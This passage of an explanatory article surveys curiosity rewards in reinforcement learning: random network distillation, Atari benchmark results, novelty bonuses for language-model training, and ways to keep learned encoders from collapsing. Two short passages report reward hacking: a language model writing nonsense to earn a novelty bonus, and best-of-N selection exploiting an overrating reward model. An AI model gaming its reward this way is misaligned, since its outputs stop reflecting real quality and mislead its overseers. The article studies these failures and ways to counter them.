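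## Freezing the encoder

If training an encoder can make the prediction error vanish or grow, the simplest defence is not to train it. A frozen encoder's features don't drift or shrink, and where the agent chooses to go doesn't affect what they contain. But the encoder still passes on any noise it passed on at the start, so a forward model that predicts a random mixture of lamp and coin can never eliminate the coin's part of the error. To remove this remaining error, Burda and colleagues changed what the agent has to predict.

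### Random network distillation

Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks that receive the same observation. The target network keeps its random initial parameters forever and turns the observation into a list of numbers. The predictor learns to output the same list. A single step runs as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the agent receives the next observation.
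2. The target network computes the features of that observation.
3. The predictor guesses those features from the same observation.
4. The agent receives the squared distance between the two lists as its curiosity reward.
5. A gradient step changes the predictor to make this distance smaller.

reward = ‖predictor(observation) − target(observation)‖²

The previous observation and the action don't appear in this formula. The predictor already sees how the coin has landed and only has to learn the target network's output for that image, so the coin is no harder for it than the lamp.

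The toy world has four possible observations, and the target network gives each a fixed number, say +1 or −1. Suppose the predictor keeps a separate estimate for each observation, starting at 0, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the target at every update. The reward for an observation is then 1.00 the first time, 0.64 the second and 0.01 the eleventh. It depends only on how often the agent has seen that observation before, so Bhaskara and Wang describe the method as a soft count-based bonus.

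Suppose the lamp's rule reverses after long training. A forward model's squared error on the lamp jumps from 0 to 4, but the RND predictor's error stays near zero because the agent has seen the lamp in both states many times. The agent therefore gets almost no reward for discovering that the switch now works the other way round. The RND predictor learns only to match the output of an arbitrary function, so its error measures how unfamiliar an observation is. An agent rewarded for this error doesn't need a world model, so it no longer makes sense to describe it as trying to disprove one.

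The method removes two of the four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list. It removes randomness because the target is deterministic, and the limits of the model because the designer can choose a predictor able to represent the target. Imperfect training remains, and the method depends on it, because a perfect learner could turn the predictor into an exact copy of the target network. The copy would be right even about images the agent had never seen, so the reward would be zero everywhere.

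Burda and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether ordinary gradient training would make a predictor match its target network on every input. They trained predictors on many images of zeros mixed with a varying number of images of a second digit, then measured the error on new images of the second digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the predictors hadn't learned to match the target on every input.

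A frozen target network can also be nearly useless from the start. It can't adjust to the scale of its inputs, so if the pixel values vary little, its features may hardly vary either, which would amount to collapse without any training. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each pixel, divide by a running standard deviation and limit the result to between −5 and 5. These statistics change as the agent explores, so the features of a given image can still shift a little even though the network's parameters are fixed.

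### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, even an excellent player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. The first level has 24 rooms, and the best earlier methods that learned without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of them. In 2018, agents trained on the RND reward alone consistently found more than half. When the game score was added to the RND reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

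Burda and colleagues compared three agents on six games with sparse rewards. One learned from the score alone, using the policy-training algorithm PPO. The second also received the RND reward. The third received the error of a forward model that predicted the next observation's features from the current observation and the action, with a random network supplying the features. These are the mean final scores:

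| Game | Score only | With RND | With forward-model error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The second and third agents both used frozen random features, so freezing can't explain the gap between them in Montezuma's Revenge. The third agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to randomly repeat the previous action, so no model could predict whether a step near the boundary would take the agent across. This instance of the noisy-TV problem left the agent with a lower score than an agent with no curiosity reward. RND avoided the problem because its predictor only had to recognize two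 familiar rooms.

Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest it did this because such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also reports that the reward handles only local exploration, such as whether to touch a particular object. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent needs two keys for the last two doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors closed. Opening those doors earns an immediate reward, and the RND reward for saving the keys was too small to offset losing it, so the agent rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

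### What unfamiliarity leaves out

Under RND, a TV with a limited set of channels eventually stops being attractive, whereas a forward model's error would stay high forever. But this takes longer when there are more images. With the toy predictor and 32 equally likely images, the average reward falls below a tenth of its initial value after about 200 presses of the remote. With 60,000 images, the number in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it takes about 380,000 presses. A real network generalizes between similar images, so its error should fall sooner.

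Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran a test of this kind in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They gave the agent an extra action that replaced the next frame with tiled grey CIFAR-10 images. RND agents without extrinsic reward explored well without this action, but the images trapped them when it was available. The researchers conclude that RND still seems vulnerable when a trap contains many new states.

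Unfamiliar observations may also fail to improve a world model. The random half of Bhaskara and Wang's grid has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, so an agent there almost never sees the same one twice. Agents that explored with the RND reward learned a less accurate world model than agents whose reward excluded the estimated irreducible error.

The opposite problem occurs when an important observation looks familiar. If a key appears in one corner of a room the agent knows well, a random network may give the room almost the same features with the key as without it. The predictor's error then stays small, and because the target network is frozen, it never becomes more sensitive to keys.

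Random targets also make the reward uneven. If the target network outputs 2 for one image and 1 for another, the toy predictor's error starts out four times as large on the first image, although both are equally new. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution and correcting the error statistically. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for states that look alike.

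### The same agent with different bonuses

The 2018 scores came from a complete system trained on about two billion frames, so they don't show how much the bonus would add to a different agent. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, held the rest of the agent fixed. They trained Rainbow, an agent that learns the value of each action and combines several improvements to earlier Atari agents, on 200 million frames per game. In separate runs, they added the RND reward, the 2017 curiosity module and two versions of pseudo-counts, an older bonus based on an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar states. For comparison, they trained agents with plain ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's parameters and uses no bonus.

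The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, the game they were tuned on. The ε-greedy agent did poorly there, while the others consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored higher. But no newer method did better than one of the pseudo-count methods from 2016, which reached about 5,000 points.

On the other five hard games, including Venture and Private Eye, the bonuses made no visible difference over ε-greedy exploration. In Gravitar, ε-greedy exploration was clearly better than some of the bonuses. On four easier games, RND and the curiosity module matched ε-greedy exploration, and pseudo-counts did worse on all but Seaquest. Taïga and colleagues point out that researchers had classified games as hard because an older agent failed at them, and that a stronger agent may not need a bonus. The fuller version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*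 (2020), concludes that recent gains in Montezuma's Revenge may come more from changes in architecture than from better exploration.

That conclusion seems right for the other hard games but less certain for Montezuma's Revenge. The study tested the RND bonus without the techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it, and with a tenth of the training. One of those techniques estimated future points and future curiosity rewards separately, so losing a game ended only the expected points, and the agent could still expect curiosity rewards from the next attempt. This made agents explore more rooms. Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques were critical to the original result but expect them to help other bonuses too. With PPO as the base agent, adding RND raised the score from 2,497 to 8,152, which a better architecture can't explain.

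Later work has weakened the game as evidence for curiosity rewards. Without any exploration bonus, DreamerV2, the agent in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), scored about the same as the curiosity module in Taïga and colleagues' study. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, which records promising places, returns to them and explores from there. It scored well above the human record of 1.2 million, after its developers had fixed a bug that turned scores over a million into large negative rewards.

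### Novelty bonuses for language models

Large pretrained networks have made it more practical to train an encoder in advance and then freeze it. Some researchers now compute curiosity rewards from the internal activity of language models.

Such models often learn mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This can only reinforce solutions the model already produces, so a bonus for unusual ones might help it find more.

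Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) use an RND bonus for this purpose in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They feed a solution, without the problem, through the language model and take the hidden states, the numbers that pass between its layers, at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. They average each layer's hidden states over the words of the solution and pass the result to a small frozen random network. A predictor for each layer learns to match the random network's 512 outputs, and the bonus is the prediction error averaged over the three layers.

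Only correct solutions receive the bonus. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave it to all solutions, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by writing new kinds of nonsense.

The random target network never changes, but its inputs are hidden states from the language model. If those came from the copy being trained, every update would shift them, and a familiar solution could look new again. Taking them from a frozen copy would prevent this.

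Adding the bonus directly to DAPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training, made the solutions more varied. But the model scored slightly lower in mathematics than with DAPO alone, and modestly lower on tests of general abilities than the model it had started from. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the reward measures only a narrow part of what a language model can do, so training doesn't repair damage to its other abilities.

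Their remedy is to give the bonus to a separate explorer model and discard that model afterwards. After removing solutions that are too long or contain repetition loops, they keep the explorer's shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in total. A student model learns to imitate these solutions and then trains with the ordinary reward. On three models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, a single round gave higher average accuracy in mathematics than DAPO did with four times as many training steps. Several rounds improved accuracy further.

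RND seems to matter less than the separation. When Punjwani and Goldblum replaced RND with either of two other novelty measures, average accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points and stayed above DAPO's. Much of the improvement also comes from the filtering. The smallest model scored slightly below DAPO on one competition test when it imitated unfiltered solutions before the final training.

*CDE* (2025) uses a simpler bonus that needs no encoder: the average surprisal of a response's words under the language model that wrote them. Because the model samples the words from its own probabilities, the divergence part of the surprisal is zero, and the average over many responses is almost entirely the model's entropy. The bonus therefore rewards the model for being unsure what to write rather than for being wrong. *CDE* caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward because an uncapped bonus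 can make training unstable. Among wrong answers, confident ones receive a smaller bonus and therefore a larger overall penalty.

### Prediction error as a penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the same kind of error to discourage unfamiliar responses in best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model, a network trained to judge quality, picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, the chosen response first improves and then gets worse, because a larger set is more likely to contain a poor response that the reward model overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, although the selection involves no training.

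Their target is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the frozen reward model. A separate predictor learns to match it on typical responses, which the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The predictor then stays fixed too. Each candidate receives

score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

A large error means that the response is unlike those the predictor trained on, and Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model's judgement is unreliable. They tested the penalty with up to 512 candidates on GSM8K and on two harder sets of problems that the predictor had not trained on. In each cell of this table, the first number is the best accuracy at any N, in percent, and the second is the accuracy at N = 512:

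| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Smallest error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most but not all of the decline on GSM8K, although the paper states that accuracy kept improving with N. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's judgements on those sets were too misleading to be worth including.

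This experiment also directly compares random and pretrained features. With λ = 0.8, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 74.9% with a random target network and 81.0% with the reward model's features, compared with 71.2% with no penalty. The random target limited some of the damage, but its peak accuracy across all N was no higher than that of the reward model alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target needs features related to the task. They suspect that a 2025 attempt by Gao and colleagues to give language models a curiosity reward had mixed results because its curiosity module was trained from scratch. Punjwani and Goldblum's better results with random targets fit this explanation reasonably well, since their random networks receive a pretrained model's hidden states.

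Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely than small ones, with a loss of 0.127 compared with 0.24 to 0.28, but they led to slightly lower accuracy at N = 512. They had also become too good at predicting features for unfamiliar responses. In the extreme case, a perfect copy would make RND useless, because its error would be zero for every response.

It is less clear how much the penalty detects beyond unusual formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong response first even though it lacked the required answer line, and the penalty moved it to 996th out of 1,000. This correction is useful, but the missing line alone may explain it. A correct solution that takes an unusual route can also have a large error, so the penalty may reject the solutions that Punjwani and Goldblum's explorers receive a bonus for finding.

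## Training an encoder that cannot collapse

Unlike a frozen encoder, an encoder that learns from prediction could learn new distinctions, provided that something stops it from discarding whatever is hard to predict. Some researchers add to the loss a requirement that constant features can't meet. Others use only the prediction loss but restrict how its gradient reaches the encoder.

### Picking the right future out of several

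A contrastive loss turns prediction into a multiple-choice question. The world model predicts the next features, and the loss compares this prediction with the features of N candidates. One candidate is the actual next observation, and the others come from elsewhere in the training batch. Each candidate gets a score s for its similarity to the prediction. The most common version, InfoNCE, is

loss = −ln [ exp(s of the actual next observation) / sum of exp(s) over all N candidates ]

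If the encoder gives every observation the same features, all the scores are equal and the loss is ln N, no better than guessing. In the lamp-and-coin world with two candidates, that loss is 0.69. An encoder that encodes the lamp can identify the right candidate whenever the two candidates' lamps differ, which happens half the time, so the loss can fall to 0.35. Encoding the coin too wouldn't lower the loss further, because the model can't predict the next flip.

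The contrastive loss rewards encoding anything that is predictable and distinctive, whether or not it is worth exploring. Ermolov and Sebe trained a contrastive encoder on frames from Montezuma's Revenge and concluded from a plot of its features that it mainly encoded repetitive animations. These help distinguish frames but reveal little about where the agent has been. Hauri and Zenke add that contrastive methods often need large batches. With only a few candidates, even crude features are enough to identify the correct one most of the time.

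### Whitening and its price

Whitening needs no wrong answers, because it fixes the spread of the features directly. Ermolov and Sebe draw pairs of frames at most two steps apart and encode each frame as a list of 32 numbers, z. They then rescale and mix these numbers over the whole batch:

v = W × (z − mean of z)

They compute the matrix W so that every number in v has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The encoder trains to reduce

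loss = average over the pairs of ‖v of one frame − v of the other‖²

A constant output has no variance, so it can't meet the requirement. An encoder that has merged two features into one can't meet it either, because the copies would be correlated.

The toy world shows the effect of this when the encoder learns from the world model's error. Suppose the encoder outputs a single feature, w1 times the lamp plus w2 times the coin, and its variance, w1² + w2², must be 1. The error is lowest when w1 is 1 and w2 is 0, so the encoder keeps the lamp and drops the coin, as a designer would want.

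A second feature has to be uncorrelated with the first, and this world contains nothing else that the model can predict:

| Uncorrelated features with variance 1 | What they have to hold | Lowest possible squared error |
|---|---|---|
| one | the lamp | 0 |
| two | the lamp and the coin | 1 |
| three | the lamp, the coin and their product | 2 |

Mixing the lamp and the coin differently between the two features doesn't help, because the total error stays at 1. A more flexible encoder doesn't help either, because the product of lamp and coin is as unpredictable as the coin. An agent with two such features collects an average reward of 1 per step, indefinitely. The constraint prevents collapse but inflates the error. It is harmless only if the world has at least as many predictable aspects as the encoder has features, and a designer rarely knows how many predictable aspects the world has.

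Ermolov and Sebe avoid part of this problem because the world model's error never trains their encoder. The reward is the error of a recurrent world model, one that carries a memory from step to step, in predicting the next 32 numbers. They trained agents on six Atari games for 50 million frames each and averaged the final scores over five runs:

| Game | RND | Best of five earlier methods | Whitened encoder | Random encoder, one run |
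|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.3 | 33.8 | 30.8 | 30.4 |
| Frostbite | 2,227 | 7,002 | 8,409 | 5,178 |
| Venture | 707 | 707 | 998 | 810 |
| Gravitar | 546 | 558 | 1,376 | 1,116 |
| Solaris | 2,051 | 4,467 | 1,268 | 903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 377 | 387 | 2,276 | 0 |

The agent with the whitened encoder did best in four of the six games. But the scores of the earlier methods come from another group's paper, and the last column suggests that much of the improvement came from the rest of the agent. In Gravitar, the same agent with an untrained random encoder scored twice as high as any earlier method. Whitening made the largest difference in Montezuma's Revenge, though the score there also fell to 397 when a network without memory replaced the recurrent world model. Both comparisons are based on a single run.

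Ermolov and Sebe also argue that their encoder would ignore a noisy TV. Its loss pulls neighbouring frames together, so the features of random pictures should all converge on their mean, which is easy to predict. They give no measurements to support this. By the same reasoning as in the toy world, the argument works if at least 32 other aspects of the scene change more slowly than the picture. If there are fewer, whitening has to fill the remaining features with something else, which could be the picture.

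The whitened numbers v have a fixed spread, but the reward uses the raw numbers z, which can grow or shrink without affecting the encoder's loss. The agent divides its reward by a running standard deviation, which corrects for these changes in scale only if they are the same everywhere.

### Penalties on variance and shape

A designer can also replace the strict requirement with penalties. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun did this in VICReg, a 2021 method for learning from pairs of altered images. Applied to a world model, its loss is

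loss = prediction error + α × spread penalty + β × covariance penalty

The spread penalty sums max(0, 1 − standard deviation) over the features, so a feature contributes nothing once its standard deviation reaches 1. The covariance penalty sums the squared covariances between different features.

In the toy world with two features and α = β = 1, the loss is lowest when one feature encodes the lamp and the other encodes the coin at half strength. That leaves an error of 0.25, compared with 1 under whitening. If β is only 0.1, the loss is lowest when the second feature copies the lamp, despite the covariance penalty. The error is then zero, but the second feature adds no information. A designer can therefore use the weights to trade inflated error against lost dimensions, and the best choice depends on how much of the world is noise.

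Checking variance and covariance also misses some degenerate features. Suppose the second feature always equals the first or its negative, with equal probability. The two are uncorrelated and can both have variance 1, yet every observation falls on one of two crossing lines. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses this X shape to argue for making the whole distribution of the features an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The paper proves that, for a given total variance, this distribution minimizes the worst-case error of several simple models trained later on the finished features, when the task is not known in advance.

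*SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) describes the LeJEPA loss as a squared prediction error plus a term that controls the distribution. This second term, called SIGReg, works in four steps:

1. It draws a set of random directions in the space of features, for example 256.
2. It projects the features of every observation in the batch onto each direction, which gives one number per observation and direction.
3. For each direction, it measures how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard bell curve.
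4. It averages the results over the directions, and draws new directions for the next batch.

If the projections match the bell curve in every direction, so does the whole distribution. For the third step, Balestriero and LeCun recommend the Epps–Pulley test, which compares averages of waves. With N observations and x for the projected numbers, it is

N × ∫ |average of exp(itx) − exp(−t²/2)|² × exp(−t²/2) dt

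where i is the square root of −1. Divided by N, this comes to 0.41 for a feature that is always zero, 0.11 for a feature that holds the lamp, and 0 for a perfect bell curve. The gradient therefore pushes the encoder away from collapse. The lamp can't bring the penalty to zero because it has only two states, so some pressure to add other content remains.

With this term, LeJEPA needs neither a stop-gradient nor a target network. Balestriero and LeCun report that a linear classifier using the features of a large frozen encoder reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They also found that the training loss closely tracked the accuracy of such classifiers. A prediction loss alone isn't a reliable guide to accuracy, because it also falls when the encoder collapses.

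They write that LeJEPA "eliminates collapse by construction." That describes the distribution the penalty aims for, but training may not reach it. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, find that SIGReg misses this target in practice. The prediction term also pulls features away from it, because prediction ties a feature vector's length to its direction, and the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari's own penalty, PolarReg, controls lengths and directions separately, and it matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. LeJEPA's features still classify photographs too well to have lost most of their information, so the finding doesn't mean that they collapse.

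None of this image work involves a curiosity reward. An equal spread in every direction is a drawback for such a reward, because a feature full of noise then contributes as much to the prediction error as one that describes the agent's position.

### Predicting a slow copy of the encoder

The other approach puts no condition on the features at all. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, built a curious agent whose world model, encoder and reward all depend on the same prediction loss. The first part of the name stands for "bootstrap your own latent", an earlier method in which a network learns about images by predicting the features that an older copy of itself produces. BYOL-Explore predicts future observations instead:

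1. The online encoder, the one in training, turns the current observation into features. There are 512 of them for Atari games.
2. A recurrent network combines these features with the last action and its summary of the past, and outputs a new summary.
3. A second recurrent network starts from this summary and receives only the agent's next actions. It updates the summary for up to K steps ahead, with K = 8 for Atari games.
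4. A predictor turns the summary for each future step into a guess at that step's features.
5. A target network, which is a slow copy of the online encoder, computes the actual features when those observations arrive.

With p for a prediction and t for its target, the loss is

loss = ‖p/‖p‖ − stop-gradient(t/‖t‖)‖²

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction. The loss is 0 if the two directions agree, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. An encoder therefore can't lower the error by shrinking its features or raise it by enlarging them. It could still bring the loss to zero by giving every observation the same direction.

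Because of the stop-gradient, the target network changes only by following the online encoder:

target ← 0.99 × target + 0.01 × online encoder

If the online encoder stood still, the target network would close half of the gap between them in 69 updates.

In the original toy world, the model predicts the lamp from the press alone, so the encoder affects the loss only through the target. A stop-gradient on the target keeps the loss from training the encoder, so its weights on the lamp and the coin don't change. In most other worlds, the model also takes the encoder's features as input, so some of the gradient still reaches the encoder.

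Guo and colleagues offer an intuition for why this training improves the features. The target network starts out random, but even random features of the future are easier to predict from an encoding that captures what matters for the future. Because the target network is a slow copy of the encoder, its features gradually come to include this information, and predicting them improves the encoder further.

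The reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the losses of all the predictions made for it at earlier steps. The agent divides this sum by a running standard deviation, subtracts the running mean and sets negative results to zero, so only observations that were harder to predict than average give a reward. As the model learns to predict these, others move above the average and start to give a reward.

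In the standard version, the policy shares the world model's encoder and recurrent network, so both the prediction loss and the total reward train them.

### Eight tasks with one apple each

Guo and colleagues tested the agent on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight tasks in simulated 3-D rooms. The agent sees through a first-person camera and must handle objects in the right order to reach a large apple, which gives the only reward. Shapes, colours and positions change at every attempt. Earlier progress on these tasks had depended on human demonstrations, but the researchers used none and trained a single agent on all eight tasks at once.

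They also used the ten Atari games that earlier work had classed as hardest to explore. The table shows average scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100, with each game or task capped at 100. Guo and colleagues took the best score during training and averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Ten Atari games | DM-HARD-8 |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6 | 69.9 |
| predicting only one step ahead | 97.5 | 50.6 |
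| without setting low rewards to zero | 92.7 | 65.5 |
| with separate encoders for policy and world model | 80.8 | not run |
| with a fixed random target network | 6.8 | 19.9 |
| RND | 78.3 | 14.4 |
| The 2017 curiosity module | 57.4 | 12.4 |
| No curiosity reward | 63.4 | 7.1 |

BYOL-Explore is clearly ahead on DM-HARD-8. It scored above the human average on four tasks, including one that requires throwing an object across a gap, and close to it on a fifth. On Atari, the agent without any curiosity reward was already above human level in five games, so the bonus had less to add. The standard BYOL-Explore agent was superhuman in eight of the ten games. *BYOL-Explore* claims superhuman performance in all ten, but only a version that predicted one step ahead and trained on sequences twice as long achieved it.

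Predicting several steps ahead helped a great deal in the 3-D tasks but slightly lowered the average on Atari, where the cap on scores hides part of its benefit. Without the cap, the standard agent's median score on the ten games was 332, compared with 200 for the version that predicts only one step ahead.

The version with separate encoders is the most informative about collapse. Its world model's encoder learned only from the prediction loss, while the policy was rewarded for finding states where that loss was high. The agent still did about as well as RND, which would be very unlikely if the encoder's output were constant. Guo and colleagues report scores but no measurements of the features, so the encoder may still have lost some distinctions between observations.

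The BYOL-Explore agents also explored without any extrinsic reward. In Montezuma's Revenge they reached more than 20 rooms on average, compared with 17 in the best published result for RND. The RND agents had an easier setting, in which losing the game didn't end their expected curiosity rewards. In Gravitar and Venture, however, BYOL-Explore scored lower than both RND and the curiosity module when all three trained on curiosity alone.

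### Why fixed targets did so badly

Keeping the target network at its random starting values hurt performance far more than any other change. Guo and colleagues conclude that learned targets are vital, and the pattern of failures in the 3-D tasks supports this. On Navigate Cubes, which mainly tests navigation, the full agent, the fixed-target version and RND all scored the maximum of 10. On the throwing task, the fixed-target version and RND scored 0, while the full agent scored 8.5 and humans averaged 5.7. Random features may be enough to register a new place but miss small changes to an object in the agent's hand.

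The Atari result is harder to interpret. The fixed-target version scored 6.8, much worse than the agent with no curiosity, while RND reached 78.3 even though its target is also random. In Freeway, the fixed-target version scored 6 points, and every other agent in the comparison scored at least 30. Poor exploration can't explain this failure, because the agent without curiosity learns Freeway easily.

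The world model may have rewarded the agent for noise because it had to predict random features of the future, as happened in Burda and colleagues' tests on Montezuma's Revenge. Or training the shared encoder to help predict arbitrary numbers may have made it less useful to the policy. A run with fixed targets and separate encoders would distinguish these explanations, but Guo and colleagues don't report one. The ablation is good evidence that this agent needs learned targets, but weaker evidence that curiosity rewards in general need them.

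The BYOL-Explore paper describes the dynamics of its test environments as fairly deterministic and leaves highly random ones to future work. Nothing in the loss would protect the agent from a noisy TV, and Jarrett and colleagues later designed a variant, BYOL-Hindsight, to provide that protection.

### Why the features keep their distance

BYOL-Explore shows that a bootstrapped encoder can work, but not why it doesn't slide into the constant solution. Tang and colleagues give a proof for a simplified case:

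- The world has a finite number of states, and the policy never changes.
- The encoder is a table, Φ, with a row for each state and a column for each feature.
- The predictor is a matrix, P, that multiplies the features of the current state to predict those of the next.
- Learning runs continuously, as if every step were infinitely small.
- At every moment, P is the best possible predictor for the current features.
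- A stop-gradient protects the target.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions ΦP. Because P is already the best predictor, changing it slightly can't lower the loss, so ΦᵀG = 0. The stop-gradient lets the encoder change only through its predictions, so Φ moves in the direction −GPᵀ. Multiplying this by Φᵀ gives −ΦᵀGPᵀ = 0, so every column of Φ moves at right angles to itself and to all the other columns. The columns therefore rotate together, and their lengths and the angles between them stay the same.

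A small example shows both conditions at work. Suppose the lamp now ignores the switch and keeps its state at nine steps out of ten, so that its expected next value is 0.8 times the current one. The encoder's only feature is w times the lamp, and the predictor multiplies it by P. Without a stop-gradient, the average loss under the best predictor is 0.36w², so the encoder shrinks w to zero. With a stop-gradient, the slope for w is

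2P(P − 0.8)w

which is zero when P is at its best value of 0.8. If P is 0.5, w grows, and if P is 0.9, w shrinks.

These two effects don't quite cancel. If P alternates between 0.7 and 0.9, its average is correct, but with a step size of 0.1, w still falls to about 12% of its starting value in a thousand updates. This fits the experiment in which Tang and colleagues added noise to the predictor and the features began to line up.

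The theorem still allows a feature to be a nonzero constant, because the proof uses the lengths and angles of the raw columns without subtracting their means, and a column with the same nonzero number for every state has nonzero length. An encoder with a single feature could therefore drift from encoding the lamp to outputting a constant without violating the theorem. With several features at right angles, only one can become constant. Letting the predictor add an offset also removes the problem, because the encoder then no longer gains by making a feature constant.

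A random encoder that is never trained also keeps its lengths and angles, so avoiding collapse is no reason to train one. Tang and colleagues' second theorem provides a reason by showing that training never lowers their measure of information. This theorem also assumes that all states are equally common, that the columns start at right angles with length 1, and that a move from any state to another is as likely as the reverse. Consider features whose expected next value is a fixed multiple of their current value. The multiple is 0.8 for the lamp, 0 for a coin flipped again at every step, and 1 for a constant. For a set of such features, the measure is the sum of the squared multiples.

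Training therefore tends to replace the coin with the lamp, which a frozen encoder can't do. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds the best set of features, and in one example with two states, the encoder gets stuck partway. When moves aren't equally likely in both directions, the measure can fall, and Tang and colleagues constructed a world with three states in which it hardly improved. For such worlds, they propose a second encoder that learns to predict backwards in time. In 30 tasks in the simulator DMLab, agents with both kinds of prediction did about as well overall as those with forward prediction alone.

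### When the policy looks for errors

The proofs assume a fixed policy, but a curious policy keeps changing which states the agent sees and what follows from them. The first theorem still holds formally, because its proof never uses the policy and only requires P to be the best predictor for the data the agent is currently collecting. But a curious policy steers the agent toward the data on which P isn't the best predictor.

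The small example gives an idea of the consequences. Suppose the agent moves to a second room, where the lamp changes its state at nine steps out of ten. The best value of P is now −0.8, while the predictor still uses 0.8. At first w shrinks quickly. Once P has passed zero, the slope for w changes sign and w grows again. If predictor and encoder both learn by very small gradient steps, and the encoder learns r times as fast, then

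w² − r × P²

stays the same throughout, however often the lamp's rule changes. Starting from w = 1 and P = 0, w can never fall below 1, even though the predictor is far from its best value much of the time. At equal speeds, w is 1.28 once the predictor has learned the first room. It dips to 1 during the move to the second room and then returns to 1.28. In the earlier calculation without a stop-gradient, a single reversal at equal speeds erased the lamp's signal for good.

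This protection weakens when the steps are larger. With a step size of 0.1, w returns only to about 1.17 after the first reversal, and the quantity above loses about a quarter of its value. Further reversals reduce it again. A policy that seeks errors causes more and larger corrections than a fixed policy would, so it should degrade the features faster. A low learning rate for the encoder reduces these losses, but we can't tell from this example how large they would be in a deep network.

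The second theorem doesn't carry over to a changing policy, because which features are predictable depends on where the agent goes. If the agent divides its time equally between the two rooms and its features don't show which room it is in, the lamp's multiple is 0, the same as the coin's, so training doesn't favor the lamp. The encoder can then keep its full range of features and still lose the one the agent was about to learn. The theory therefore gives fairly good grounds for expecting a curious agent's encoder to avoid total collapse, but much weaker grounds for expecting it to keep any particular distinction.

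### World models without reconstruction

Hauri and Zenke cite Tang and colleagues' theory as the reason for the faster-learning predictor in Dreamer-CDP. The agent's targets come from its current encoder rather than a slow copy, and they depend only on the observation, not on the agent's memory. The loss compares the directions of the prediction and the target, as in BYOL-Explore.

Besides Dreamer itself, Hauri and Zenke compared the agent on Crafter with two other variants that don't rebuild images. MuDreamer learns from inferring actions and from estimating future reward. DreamerPro sorts images into clusters and predicts the cluster of an altered copy:

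| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% | not reported |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% | 9.8 |

The Crafter score gives extra weight to achievements that agents rarely reach. Dreamer-CDP matches Dreamer on this score, given that results varied by about two points between runs, but it collected less total reward. Hauri and Zenke suggest that MuDreamer fell behind because actions have only weak effects on Crafter's images, as in Montezuma's Revenge. In other tests, MuDreamer matched Dreamer, and it did better when natural scenes filled the background, where rebuilding the image means modeling irrelevant detail.

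Besides predicting features, Dreamer-CDP needs Dreamer's losses that keep the world model's internal state consistent with its own forecasts. Without them, its score fell to 6.3%. When Hauri and Zenke stopped the reward predictor from training the rest of the model, the score fell only to 12.7%. The encoder therefore doesn't depend on extrinsic reward to stay useful, which matters for an agent that has yet to find any. But Dreamer-CDP's policy trains on the game's reward, so it has no incentive to look for its world model's errors. Among these agents, only BYOL-Explore combines a bootstrapped encoder with a policy rewarded for finding those errors.

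## Rewarding what can still be learnt

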